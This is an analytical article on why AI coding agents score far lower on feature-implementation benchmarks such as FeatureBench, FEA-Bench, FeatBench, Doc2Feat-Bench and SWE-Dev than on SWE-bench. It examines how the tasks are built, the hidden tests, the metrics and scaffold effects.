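# Score gaps between issue-resolution and feature-implementation benchmarks

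## What do the two kinds of benchmark ask, and how are they graded?

Researchers test AI coding systems by giving them tasks in real software repositories and running automated tests on the code they write. A repository contains a software project's source files, tests and documentation, along with a record of past changes. There are two main kinds of task. In issue resolution, the system changes the repository to settle a reported issue, usually a bug. In feature implementation, it adds new behaviour or extends existing behaviour.

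SWE-bench, the best-known issue-resolution benchmark, consists mostly of bug fixes, and recent models solve most of the tasks in its screened version. They do much worse on feature-implementation benchmarks. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 74.4% on SWE-bench and 11.0% on the paper's own feature tasks. To interpret such a gap, one has to know what a task looks like and what counts as passing it.

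### From base commit to verdict

A task starts from a base commit, the saved version of the code from just before the change in question. The agent (a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands) gets that code and a problem statement in ordinary English. It works until it ends the attempt or hits a limit. Its output is a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. An evaluation script applies the patch, runs tests that the agent has not seen, and records whether they passed, without anyone reviewing the code.

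Each task also has a reference patch, often called the gold patch, which is the benchmark's known solution. The agent does not see it and does not need to reproduce it, since a quite different patch may pass the same tests. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) cautions that a pass does not establish that the project's maintainers would accept the patch, or that the tests cover all the behaviour that matters. This caution applies to every score here.

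The hidden tests are of two types. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the change and must pass after it, so they show whether the agent made the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the change and must still pass after it, so they show whether the agent broke existing behavior. Benchmark builders usually sort the tests automatically by running the relevant test files with and without the reference patch and comparing the logs.

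These tests produce two metrics. The resolved rate, which some papers call the success rate, is the share of tasks on which every required fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. The passed rate gives partial credit: it is the fraction of a task's fail-to-pass tests that pass, averaged over all tasks. If an agent attempts two tasks with ten fail-to-pass tests each, passes all ten in one and nine in the other, and breaks nothing, its passed rate is 95% and its resolved rate is 50%. The passed rate excludes pass-to-pass tests, so an agent can score 100% on a task and still not resolve it because it broke existing functionality.

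Both scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model. The scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, manages its context and runs its commands; OpenHands and Claude Code are examples. Small practical differences between scaffolds affect scores. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) describe SWE-agent, a scaffold whose file viewer shows 100 lines at a time and whose editing tool checks for code errors. They cite a rise from 62.3% to 70.2% for Claude 3.7 with a custom scaffold, and a ten-point difference for GPT-4o between two public scaffolds. These differences are much smaller than the fall from 74% to 11%, but they are large enough to distort a comparison between two benchmarks if the scaffolds differ too.

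### How SWE-bench came together

SWE-bench draws on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. Users and developers file tickets there, called issues, for bugs, requests and other work. Developers propose changes to the code by opening pull requests, which the maintainers can review and merge. When a merged pull request closes an issue, the pair makes a natural test item because the issue can serve as the question and the pull request contains an answer.

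Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 93,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a script looked for phrases such as "fixes #24"), and that changed the project's test files. This left 11,407 candidates. They then installed each version of the code, ran the tests before and after the developers' change, and dropped every candidate that would not install or run, or that had no fail-to-pass test, which left 2,294 tasks. The median task has a 140-word description and a reference patch that changes about 15 lines, usually in a single function. Its grade depends on one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

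Jimenez and colleagues also removed all tasks whose tests fail at the base commit with an import or attribute error, which happens when a test calls a function that does not exist yet. They reasoned, sensibly, that an agent cannot guess the name the developers chose, but many features consist of new functions and classes. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025) deliberately kept such tasks in *Doc2Feat-Bench*, a feature benchmark built from 10 of the same 12 projects, and 276 of its 634 tasks show these errors. SWE-bench's tilt towards bugs therefore probably comes partly from this filter, and not only from what people file on GitHub.

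Most scores today are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI made with SWE-bench's authors after finding that some of the original tasks were nearly impossible. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` argument. The hidden test required the library to raise a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion that the agent cannot see.

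According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three of them separately labelled each task from 0 to 3 for two faults: a problem statement too vague to work from, and fail-to-pass tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 for either fault. One task that passed the screening is a bug in the algebra library SymPy. The issue gives the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` and the error it triggers, and the test checks that the same input now produces the right answer.

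The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI concedes that this was probably too strict, since any one of a task's three annotators could get it removed. OpenAI then kept as many of the longer remaining tasks as it could and chose the rest of the 500 at random. Even so, the annotators estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

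Estimates of how many SWE-bench tasks are feature requests vary. Zhou and colleagues put the share at about 18 to 22%. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classes 87% of SWE-bench Verified tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactorings (changes that reorganise code without altering what it does). Jimenez and colleagues counted the labels that maintainers had attached to the issues and found 442 for bugs and 167 for features, but most of the 2,289 labels, such as "help wanted", don't indicate either type.

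The higher figure may describe the full set and the lower one the screened set. If so, the screening removed feature requests more often than bug reports, which would be plausible because feature requests tend to be vaguer. However, Zhou and colleagues list SWE-bench at 500 tasks in their comparison table, so they may mean the same set as Amazon, in which case the two counts disagree. By any of these counts, most tasks are bug fixes, but a SWE-bench score already includes some feature work.

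### One bug fix and one feature

Jimenez and colleagues describe a SWE-bench task from Sphinx, a tool that generates software documentation. The issue reports that Sphinx's napoleon extension does not properly format a section headed "Other Parameters" when a certain setting is on. It also includes the code the writer suspected was at fault, an example that reproduces the error, and the versions of the packages involved.

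The model was SWE-Llama, which Jimenez and colleagues had trained for the benchmark. It worked without a modern scaffold and received the relevant files directly. It edited the correct function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The reference patch checks the setting first and then copies what a neighbouring function does. One of the hidden tests generates documentation with the setting off and checks the output. The model's patch failed that test and was graded unresolved.

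As an example of a feature task, Zhou and colleagues describe making the Transformers library, a widely used collection of pretrained AI models, compatible with Qwen3, a family of language models. FeatureBench's builders create such a task by taking a version of a library in which the feature already exists and its tests pass, then removing the feature. The agent has to put it back. For Qwen3, the agent therefore starts from a recent version of Transformers with Qwen3 support removed, whereas a developer doing this job in real life would start from a version that had never supported Qwen3. The reference patch is the code that was removed.

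The paper mentions the Qwen3 task only briefly, but it prints the text of a smaller task of the same type from Liger-Kernel, a library of fast low-level routines for training AI models. The missing feature is layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the numbers passing through a neural network to keep their mean and spread steady. The steps correspond to those of the Sphinx task as follows.

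| Step | Sphinx bug fix (SWE-bench) | Layer normalisation (FeatureBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | The project as it stood before the developers' fix | A finished version of the project, minus the feature and its test file |
| Problem statement | An issue from the project's GitHub page | A specification that a script and a language model produced from the removed code |
| Help with names and places | Only what the issue happens to contain | The file path, function signature and expected behaviour |
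| Agent's job | Correct a function that behaves wrongly | Write a function that is not there, and whatever it depends on |
| Hidden tests | Those from the developers' pull request | The feature's own test file, plus test files for other features |
| Verdict | Resolved if every required test passes | Resolved if every required test passes |

The last row is the same in both columns, which is why people compare the two percentages. Almost everything above it differs. FeatureBench gives the agent much more text, with statements averaging 4,818 words, against 195 for a SWE-bench issue. Much of that text is interface hints, which are names, signatures or import paths that let the agent's code fit the hidden tests. FeatureBench needs them for the same reason that Jimenez and colleagues dropped tasks with unknown names. The instructions warn the agent that a wrong name or output format may reduce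 the whole task's score to zero, and they forbid it to open the project's GitHub page, which contains the answer.

However, the agent has much more code to write. The Liger-Kernel tasks involve about 540 lines of removed code on average, while the median SWE-bench fix changes about 15. The model working on the Sphinx task could have succeeded by imitating the neighbouring function. An agent working on the layer normalisation task knows exactly where its code must go but has to write nearly all of it.

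FeatureBench is one of five feature benchmarks that supply most of the evidence on the gap. They share the use of hidden tests and not a great deal else:

- FEA-Bench has 1,401 tasks from pull requests that add components such as functions or classes, and the agent gets their signatures.
- SWE-Dev has tasks derived from a project's unit tests, with requirements that a language model wrote.
- Doc2Feat-Bench has 634 tasks, 114 of them checked by hand, in which the problem statement is a change to the project's public documentation.
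- FeatBench has 156 tasks from pull requests that modify existing functions without adding or deleting any, and the agent gets no interface hints.
- FeatureBench has 200 tasks made by cutting working features out of finished code.

Shayanfar and colleagues ran the same six agent configurations on three of the five (FEA-Bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench). They remark that these three use "feature implementation" for different kinds of change. Low scores on different benchmarks may therefore have different causes, so it is risky to treat the gap as a single phenomenon before looking at each benchmark.

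Do the same models score lower on features than on issues across these benchmarks, and by how much? Where they do, does the gap reflect the models' abilities, or does it come from task size, the information given to the agent, the grading, and the reliability of the SWE-bench scores used for comparison?

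## What does each feature benchmark count as a feature?

A score on a feature benchmark depends on which code changes the benchmark counts as features. FEA-Bench, FeatBench and Doc2Feat-Bench select features from developers' pull requests. SWE-Dev and FeatureBench remove features from finished code for the agent to reimplement.

### Features found in pull requests

In *FEA-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identify features by the form of the code change. A pull request can qualify if it adds functions or classes, which they call new components. They started with 8,000 popular Python packages and kept about 600 that had a licence and more than 1,000 pull requests. They then tried a standard installation of each and kept those where the tests of at least one early pull request ran successfully. Adding the packages from SWE-bench gave them 119 repositories, 83 of which supplied tasks.

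For each pull request, a script listed the new components (functions and classes) that the reference patch added. Li and colleagues kept the pull request only if these made up more than 25% of the edited lines. They set the threshold low because a new component usually needs changes to the code around it. Some of the remaining pull requests had another main purpose, so GPT-4o read each description and judged whether the aim was a new feature. In the resulting 1,401 tasks, new components make up 67.8% of the edited lines on average, compared with 14.7% in SWE-bench Verified.

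The agent gets the text of the pull request and any linked issues, along with each new component's signature (its name and inputs) and docstring (a short description inside the function). Li and colleagues call the task "semi-guided" because the agent knows which components to write but has to work out how to implement them and what else in the repository must change.

FEA-Bench acknowledges that its sample misses much early feature work, which developers often did before a project had a rigorous review process or had moved to GitHub. The benchmark therefore mostly tests additions to established projects.

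According to Shayanfar and colleagues, FeatBench allows only edits to existing functions. This is nearly the opposite of FEA-Bench's rule, so hardly any pull request could qualify for both benchmarks. For example, a new command for a program would normally need a new function and would suit FEA-Bench, while a new option for an existing command might need only edits to existing functions and would suit FeatBench.

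A language model rewrites each FeatBench pull request as a problem statement and leaves out implementation hints. The rule about functions probably makes this workable, because the tests can call existing functions and the agent doesn't have to guess function names. The agent still has to find the right functions to change, whereas FEA-Bench gives its agents hints that partly identify them.

For Doc2Feat-Bench, Jiang and colleagues use the developers' labels. Many projects publish release notes with each version, and some notes label every entry as a feature, an enhancement or a bug fix and link it to a pull request. Jiang and colleagues count a change as a feature addition if it introduces a capability that users can see or extends an existing one, such as export to a new file format. They exclude bug fixes, performance tuning and refactoring. This definition doesn't depend on whether the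 code change adds functions, so it covers the kinds of change in both FEA-Bench and FeatBench.

Ten of SWE-bench's 12 projects had suitable release notes (Flask and SymPy do not label their features), and these led to 3,263 pull requests. Jiang and colleagues kept the 1,571 that changed the source code, tests and documentation and that maintainers had merged before 15 August 2024. They then set up working environments and dropped every candidate without a fail-to-pass test, which left 634 tasks.

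The agent reads only the documentation change, with links and pull request numbers masked so that it can't look up the answer. Documentation is written for users and may not mention a name that the tests need. A script therefore collects hints, which are names that the pull request introduces in both the source files and the test files but that don't appear in the documentation change. If a pull request adds the functions `load_table` and `parse_row`, the tests call only `load_table`, and the documentation mentions neither, the hint is `load_table`. The benchmark comes in one version with these hints and one without.

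Developers' labels do not always identify features correctly. To make the verified subset, annotators screened 238 tasks and rejected 77 for unclear descriptions and others for poor tests or other serious problems, which left 114. When Jiang and colleagues re-examined the 77, they found that 19.5% were not really features. One was a scikit-learn change that made logistic regression faster by adding a private module. The release notes list it as an enhancement, and a user would notice the speed, but there is no new behaviour for an agent to implement. In another 42.9% of the 77, the documentation change was just a brief changelog entry that did not explain how to use the feature.

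### Features cut out of finished code

*SWE-Dev* (Du, Cai and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature through its tests. A test file usually checks one module or function of the software, so the code it runs roughly outlines a feature. Du and colleagues took 8,000 popular Python packages and kept 1,072 whose test suites they could run successfully, which gave them 9,314 test files. They ran each file, recorded which functions called which, and arranged the calls in a tree with the tests at its root.

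The core functions were identified from the shape of the call tree, and the code inside them was deleted. GPT-4o then wrote a requirements document from the test file and the deleted functions' docstrings, adding detail where the docstrings were thin. This produced 14,000 training tasks and 500 test tasks that share no repositories. Test tasks count as easy if the call tree is one or two levels deep and as hard if it is deeper. A hard task typically involves at least five functions that depend on each other.

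Zhou and colleagues object that SWE-Dev's builders never checked whether the rest of the project still worked after the deletion. Their own pipeline for FeatureBench also runs from tests to code, but with more checks:

1. **Choose test files.** Someone writes installation commands for each of the 24 repositories, which takes about three minutes, and scripts do the rest. The testing tool pytest finds the test files and runs them. A file that passes completely can become the basis of a task, and its tests become the fail-to-pass tests.
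2. **Trace the calls.** While the tests run, Python's built-in tracing tool records which functions run and what they call.
3. **Build the dependency graph.** Each function becomes a node in a graph, with links to the functions it depends on. The node also records whether any pass-to-pass test used the function.
4. **Identify the target.** A test file imports the code it is meant to test along with general helpers. A language model reads the file and separates the two.
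5. **Separate code that other features need.** The pass-to-pass tests come from up to five other test files that have different targets. Starting from the target functions, a program follows the links in the graph. It keeps any function that the pass-to-pass tests use, marks the others for removal, and moves on to what those depend on. It stops when it runs out of functions or reaches a limit of between 3,000 and 5,000 lines.
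6. **Remove and verify.** A script deletes the marked code. The pass-to-pass tests must still pass, the fail-to-pass tests must now fail, and all of them must pass once the script puts the code back.
7. **Generate the prompt.** Scripts take the signatures and docstrings from the removed code, and a language model writes any docstrings that are missing.

Suppose a test file targets function A, which calls B and C, and a pass-to-pass test also uses C. The program removes A and B and keeps C. The agent has to write A and B, or other code that does the same job, and can call C.

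The FeatureBench pipeline produced 3,825 environments. Zhou and colleagues kept the 200 tasks that required more than 100 lines of code, had at least 10 fail-to-pass tests, and had a test file dating from after May 2022. FeatureBench therefore excludes small features by design, although developers often add them.

The boundaries of the removed features are also somewhat arbitrary. When experts checked 605 imports, they found 158 genuine targets. The language model had found about 141 of these and had wrongly marked about 33 helpers as targets. More importantly, the program treats code as shared only if at least one of up to five other test files runs it. Code that other features use may therefore be removed with the target, and the agent then has to rebuild that too.

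Zhou and colleagues also describe the verification inconsistently. In their main text, they say that the reduced code must fail every fail-to-pass test, but in their appendix they allow some tests to keep passing, up to 30% in the configuration file printed there. If the looser rule applied, an agent that wrote nothing could still earn partial credit on some tasks, though this would not affect the resolved rate.

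FeatureBench has two levels of tasks. In Level 1 (L1), the agent extends an existing repository that lacks the feature. In Level 2 (L2), the agent has no repository and builds the feature as a separate package, using only the description and interface. The evaluators install this package, then restore the original project and run the tests against the agent's version. The published scores imply about 166 L1 tasks and 34 L2 tasks, so the overall result mostly reflects L1.

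Zhou and colleagues print the L1 and L2 prompts for the layer normalisation task. Both contain the same task description, which asks the agent to integrate its function with the existing Liger-Kernel framework. At L2, the agent cannot see that framework and the instructions forbid calling any of its code, so the agent has to ignore a requirement that makes sense only at L1.

The five benchmarks compare as follows.

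| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Input | Hints | Tasks | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEA-Bench | Pull requests from 83 repositories | Pull request text and linked issues | Signatures and docstrings | 1,401 | New functions or classes, with related edits |
| FeatBench | Pull requests | A language model's rewrite of the pull request information | None | 156 | Edits to existing functions |
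| Doc2Feat-Bench | Release notes of 10 projects | The documentation change | Optional list of names | 634, of which 114 verified | Any new or extended behaviour that users can see |
| SWE-Dev | Test files from 39 repositories (test set) | Requirements document | Expanded docstrings | 500, plus 14,000 for training | Restoring deleted functions |
| FeatureBench | Test files from 24 repositories | Generated specification | File paths, signatures and docstrings | 200 | Restoring a removed feature (L1) or writing it without the repository (L2) |

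### Is restoring code the same as developing a feature?

Zhou and colleagues had good reason to work backwards from finished code. Developers often build a substantial feature over several pull requests, spread over a long period and mixed in with other work. Many pull requests also lack labels showing which feature they belong to. A benchmark built from single pull requests may capture only pieces of such a feature, whereas a test file can cover all of it.

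The disadvantage is that the agent works in a project already adapted to the feature. Developers adding a feature for the first time often have to rearrange existing code, for instance by moving shared logic or changing what a function accepts. In an L1 task, much of that work is already done. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining code shows how the feature fits in and gives clues to its expected behaviour.

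Li and colleagues mention a related problem with code-completion benchmarks, where the model fills in a missing line or function body. The surrounding code comes from a later state of the project than a developer would have had, so it can reveal information about the missing part. FeatureBench removes much more than one function, which leaves fewer clues of this kind but does not eliminate them. SWE-Dev has the same problem.

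It is less clear how completely the features are removed. Zhou and colleagues say that they remove definitions and imports as well as function bodies, and they criticise an earlier benchmark, commit0, for leaving the definitions in place. Shayanfar and colleagues, who ran all 200 tasks, report that most of them keep the signatures as stubs (functions with a name and inputs but no working code). The prompt provides signatures and file paths anyway, so the stubs probably give the agent little extra information. They would still show it where in a file the code belongs.

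Restoring code may be harder than the original development in one respect. The program follows calls through the graph regardless of when developers wrote each function, so it can remove helpers that existed long before the feature. The agent then has to write helpers that the original developers already had.

On balance, L1 tests whether an agent can write a large, precisely specified component that works with the code around it, which is part of feature development. It hardly tests whether the agent can decide how existing code should change to accommodate something new. FeatBench tests that more directly. The worry about clues in the surrounding code doesn't apply to L2, but an L2 agent doesn't extend a repository at all.

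### How different are the changes?

Shayanfar and colleagues wanted to choose a benchmark for feature implementation but could not tell which abilities each one measured, so they compared the reference patches directly. Their study covers 2,487 tasks: all tasks in FEA-Bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench, the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and 230 from SWE-Gym Lite, a second issue-resolution collection with different repositories. They also ran six agent configurations once on every task, for a total of 14,922 runs. Three configurations used Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) in Claude Code, and three used Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models, with 9 billion to 397 billion parameters, in Qwen Code, a similar scaffold.

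They describe each reference patch by its Spread, Novelty and Centrality.

**Spread** measures how widely a change is distributed across the repository. One indicator is the share of the repository's directories that lie on the paths to the changed files. Another, based on entropy, measures how evenly the changed lines are divided among those files. For a patch that changes two files, a 90/10 split scores 0.47 and an even split scores 1.

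**Novelty** is the share of changed lines that are additions:

Novelty = lines added / (lines added + lines deleted)

A patch that adds 60 lines and deletes 20 scores 60/80, or 0.75. One that replaces 15 lines with 15 others scores 0.5, and one that only adds lines scores 1. The name is a little misleading, because a new comment raises the score as much as a line of a new algorithm.

**Centrality** measures how important the affected code is to the project. It combines four indicators: how many of the repository's import links lead to the affected modules, how many lead from them, what share of the commits in the previous 180 days touched the changed files, and how much of the project's code, weighted by complexity, lies in the changed functions.

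Shayanfar and colleagues then grouped the benchmarks on each measure. They separated two benchmarks only if the difference was statistically significant and at least 0.2 standard deviations. Every pair of benchmarks differs on at least two of the three measures, and the three feature benchmarks are never all in the same group.

This is good evidence that the benchmarks are not interchangeable, but it is of little use for judging how much they differ. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small. The two issue-resolution benchmarks also differ from each other on all three measures, so these differences do not distinguish fixing issues from adding features.

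Most of the particular differences follow from the construction rules. FeatBench falls into the same Novelty group as SWE-Gym Lite, below the other two feature benchmarks, as expected for edits to existing functions. By this measure, its features look more like bug fixes than like the features in FEA-Bench. FeatureBench's Novelty scores cluster near 1 because its reference patches put back code that a script removed. Shayanfar and colleagues warn against taking this to mean that the agent must invent that much new functionality. FEA-Bench has the lowest Centrality of the three, probably because newly added code has little history and not much depends on it yet.

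The rules also affect how large an agent's successful patches are relative to the reference patches. For the 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved, Shayanfar and colleagues compared the number of files, lines and functions in its patch with the number in the reference patch. By all three counts, Opus's patches were larger than the reference on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench. On the other benchmarks, the typical patch was about the same size as the reference.

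Documentation partly explains the FeatureBench result. Comments and docstrings make up 33.8% of the lines in its reference patches, and an agent can pass the tests without them. An agent that restored all the code and none of the documentation would write about two-thirds as many lines. It would still change as many files and functions, so documentation cannot explain why Opus's patches changed fewer of both. Opus may have found more compact solutions, or the tests may not have covered everything that the removed code did.

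The larger patches on FeatBench are consistent with the idea that an agent makes broader changes without hints. But Shayanfar and colleagues did not test the same tasks with and without hints, and the benchmarks differ in many other ways. The comparison also includes only the tasks that Opus resolved in each benchmark, which may not be typical of the rest.

The size of successful patches also depends heavily on the agent. Across all five benchmarks, 17% of successful patches from Claude Haiku changed roughly as many files as the reference patch, compared with 41% from Claude Sonnet and 54% from Claude Opus. For the Qwen configurations, 60 to 70% of successful patches changed more than twice as many files as the reference.

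## How far do the same models' scores fall?

The published gaps vary, as one would expect when the feature benchmarks' tasks differ so much. In the papers on FeatureBench and Doc2Feat-Bench, every model with scores on both a feature benchmark and SWE-bench Verified does worse on features, by 32 to 70 percentage points. The table gives resolved rates in per cent.

| Feature benchmark | Model | Scaffold on feature tasks | Reasoning setting | SWE-bench Verified | Feature tasks | Difference | Ratio |
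|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureBench (February 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | Not stated | 74.4 | 11.0 | 63.4 | 6.8 |
| FeatureBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenHands | Not stated | 74.4 | 10.5 | 63.9 | 7.1 |
| FeatureBench | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | Low | 74.2 | 5.0 | 69.2 | 14.8 |
| FeatureBench | Gemini 3 Pro | OpenHands | Low | 74.2 | 4.5 | 69.7 | 16.5 |
| FeatureBench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | OpenHands | Not stated | 60.0 | 5.5 | 54.5 | 10.9 |
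| FeatureBench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | OpenHands | Not stated | 55.4 or 69.6 | 3.5 | 51.9 or 66.1 | 15.8 or 19.9 |
| Doc2Feat-Bench Verified (2026) | Claude 4 Sonnet | OpenHands | Not stated | 70.4 | 25.4 | 45.0 | 2.8 |
| Doc2Feat-Bench Verified | Qwen3-Coder-480B | OpenHands | Not stated | 69.6 | 37.7 | 31.9 | 1.8 |

Zhou and colleagues got their best result, 12.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex with medium reasoning in the company's Codex scaffold. The table omits this configuration because they list no SWE-bench score for it.

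The difference and the ratio can rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.5's difference of 63.4 points means that out of 100 tasks of each kind, it would resolve about 63 more issues than features. The difference is easy to picture, but it can never exceed the SWE-bench score, so it makes weaker models look better. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a smaller difference than Opus even though it resolves only half as many features. The ratio accounts for DeepSeek's lower SWE-bench score. Opus succeeds about a seventh as often on features as on issues, and DeepSeek about an eleventh as often.

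The ratio is unstable when the feature score is close to zero. If Qwen3-Coder had resolved one more of FeatureBench's 200 tasks, its higher ratio would have dropped from 19.9 to 17.4, while the difference between its scores would have fallen by only half a point. The ratio also depends on whether it compares successes or failures. Opus fails 25.6% of SWE-bench tasks and 89.0% of FeatureBench tasks, so it fails only 3.5 times as often on FeatureBench.

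### Which comparisons hold the scaffold fixed?

The two best-known scores, 74.4% and 11.0%, probably don't come from exactly the same model. The 11.0% comes from Claude Code, and Zhou and colleagues note on the project's website that Claude Code may route some operations to other models, such as the smaller Claude Haiku, even when the user has selected Opus. This seems to have made little difference, since Opus resolved 22 tasks in Claude Code and 21 in OpenHands. Gemini 3 Pro's scores in its two scaffolds also differ by one task.

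The scaffold used for the SWE-bench scores is harder to identify. Zhou and colleagues list two scores for Qwen3-Coder, 55.4% and 69.6%, in separate columns. Jiang and colleagues report the same 69.6% for Qwen3-Coder with OpenHands, so the second column most likely contains OpenHands scores and the first contains scores from some other scaffold. The scores for Opus, Gemini and DeepSeek are all in the first column.

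If this reading is right, Qwen3-Coder's 69.6% on SWE-bench and 3.5% on FeatureBench is the only FeatureBench comparison that uses the same scaffold for both scores. The gap is about 66 points, compared with 52 when calculated from the SWE-bench score of 55.4%. The 14-point difference between the two SWE-bench scores is larger than the scaffold effects that Brand and Denain cite, but far smaller than either gap.

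The reasoning setting may matter more for Gemini. Zhou and colleagues ran it with low reasoning on FeatureBench, and if its 74.2% on SWE-bench came from a higher setting, the table overstates its gap. Gemini also often sent tool calls in the wrong format, which would lower its score regardless of how well it writes features.

Both Doc2Feat-Bench pairs use OpenHands for both benchmarks, although the versions and limits may differ. The same scaffold can still work better on one benchmark than on the other. Jiang and colleagues also tried Agentless, a scaffold that locates the relevant code in a fixed series of steps and then writes a patch. With Agentless, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-Coder each resolved 32 of the 114 verified tasks. With OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder resolved 43 and Claude 4 Sonnet resolved 29.

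Much of the difference between Claude and Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands comes from patches that the evaluation could not apply to the code. Claude produced a usable patch for 68% of the tasks and Qwen3-Coder for 92%. Among the usable patches, 37% of Claude's and 41% of Qwen3-Coder's resolved the task. Part of Claude's 45-point gap therefore comes from tasks where its OpenHands runs did not produce a usable patch.

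The verified subset is also easier than the full Doc2Feat-Bench. Four models run on both with Agentless averaged 18.2% on the verified tasks and 10.7% on all 634. The verified subset is the right one to compare with SWE-bench Verified because both are screened. Comparing unscreened feature tasks with screened issues would give a larger gap.

Qwen3-Coder is the most informative model in the table because it has OpenHands scores on all three benchmarks: 69.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 37.7% on Doc2Feat-Bench Verified and 3.5% on FeatureBench. Its two feature scores differ by 34 points, slightly more than the 32-point drop from SWE-bench Verified to Doc2Feat-Bench Verified. So for this model, the choice of feature benchmark matters at least as much as the switch from issues to features.

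### The same projects on both sides

To check whether FeatureBench is harder only because its projects are harder, Zhou and colleagues looked at just the tasks from the eight repositories it shares with SWE-bench. Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenHands resolved 5.2% of them. Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder resolved none.

Zhou and colleagues do not state the size of this subset, but their results for individual repositories imply that Opus resolved two of the three scikit-learn tasks, one of the 12 tasks from the plotting library seaborn, and none in the other six repositories. The share resolved rounds to 5.2% only if those three tasks are out of 58.

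So the gap does not shrink when the projects match. For Opus, it grows to 69 points, or a ratio of 14. There are two reasons for caution:

- Only the FeatureBench side is restricted. The 74.4% still covers all 12 SWE-bench projects, including the four that FeatureBench lacks. Opus's SWE-bench score on the eight shared projects may be different, though it would have to be drastically lower to explain the gap.
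- With 58 tasks, the scores are imprecise. Three successes are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2% to 14%, and no successes with a rate of up to about 6%.

Opus's 5.2% on the shared repositories is only half its score on the full set, and the results by repository suggest that mlflow and Liger-Kernel account for the difference. In OpenHands, Opus resolved 21 tasks in total. Ten of these were among the 49 tasks from mlflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects, and four were among the seven from Liger-Kernel. On the other 22 repositories it resolved seven of 144 tasks, or 4.9%, which is almost the same as its rate on the shared ones.

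Opus scores low on the SWE-bench projects because they do not include the two repositories where it does well, so they don't seem to be unusually hard for it. The headline figure of 11.0% also depends heavily on the mix of repositories. Tasks from mlflow accounted for 12 of Opus's 22 successes in Claude Code, and with fewer of them the overall score would have been several points lower.

GPT-5.1-Codex's successes are similarly concentrated, with 14 of 25 in mlflow. But it did better than Opus on the shared repositories, where its results imply six successes out of 58, or 10.3%. That is close to its 12.5% on the full set, so the halving that Zhou and colleagues report for Opus does not apply to every model.

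### Extending a repository or starting from nothing

SWE-bench always gives the agent an existing repository. Within FeatureBench, only the L1 tasks do so, while the L2 tasks require the agent to write the feature as a separate package. If L2 were responsible for the low scores, the comparison with SWE-bench would be unfair. Zhou and colleagues report the two levels separately:

| Configuration | L1 resolved (%) | L2 resolved (%) |
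|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex, Codex | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 11.4 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, OpenHands | 11.4 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, OpenHands | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenHands | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, OpenHands | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Leaving out L2 changes very little: Opus's score in Claude Code rises from 11.0% to 11.4%.

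Zhou and colleagues conclude that L2 is substantially harder, as one would expect when agents can't see any surrounding code, but their scores are weak evidence for this. There are only about 34 L2 tasks, and each configuration solved between one and three of them. Three of the seven configurations scored higher on L2 than on L1. The drop may well be real for the stronger models, but two successes out of 34 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 2% or as high as 19%.

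### Scores without a matching SWE-bench result

SWE-Dev seems at first to contradict the general pattern. Du and colleagues ran eight models in OpenHands, and the best of them did well:

| Model | Easy tasks (%) | Hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, thinking | 86.3 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 4.5, thinking | 84.8 | 53.6 |
| Kimi K2, thinking | 83.9 | 50.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 81.8 | 51.1 |
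| GLM-4.5 | 71.8 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 43.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 29.7 | 6.1 |

Each half of the test set has 250 tasks, so Claude 4.1 Opus averages 71%, about the same as Claude 4 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified. The gap might therefore seem to disappear on this benchmark.

The SWE-Dev scores are probably not resolved rates. Du and colleagues call their metric Pass@1, which normally means the share of tasks that a model solves at the first attempt. With 250 tasks, that share has to be a multiple of 0.4%, but Claude 4.1 Opus scores 56.44% on the hard tasks, which would be 141.1 tasks. Averaging over several runs could produce such a fraction, but so could averaging the share of tests passed in each task. Du and colleagues used that same share as the reward when they trained models on these tasks. On FeatureBench, the average share of tests passed by Opus 4.5 is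 about four times its resolved rate, so it would be a mistake to compare SWE-Dev scores with SWE-bench scores until it is clear what the SWE-Dev metric measures.

FEA-Bench reports a resolved rate, as SWE-bench does, but it would be unfair to compare its scores with today's SWE-bench scores, which come from agents with tools. Li and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, which had to write the whole patch in a single response without running any code. Each model received either the files that the reference patch edits or files found by a keyword search. DeepSeek-R1 did best, resolving 10.5% of the 1,401 tasks.

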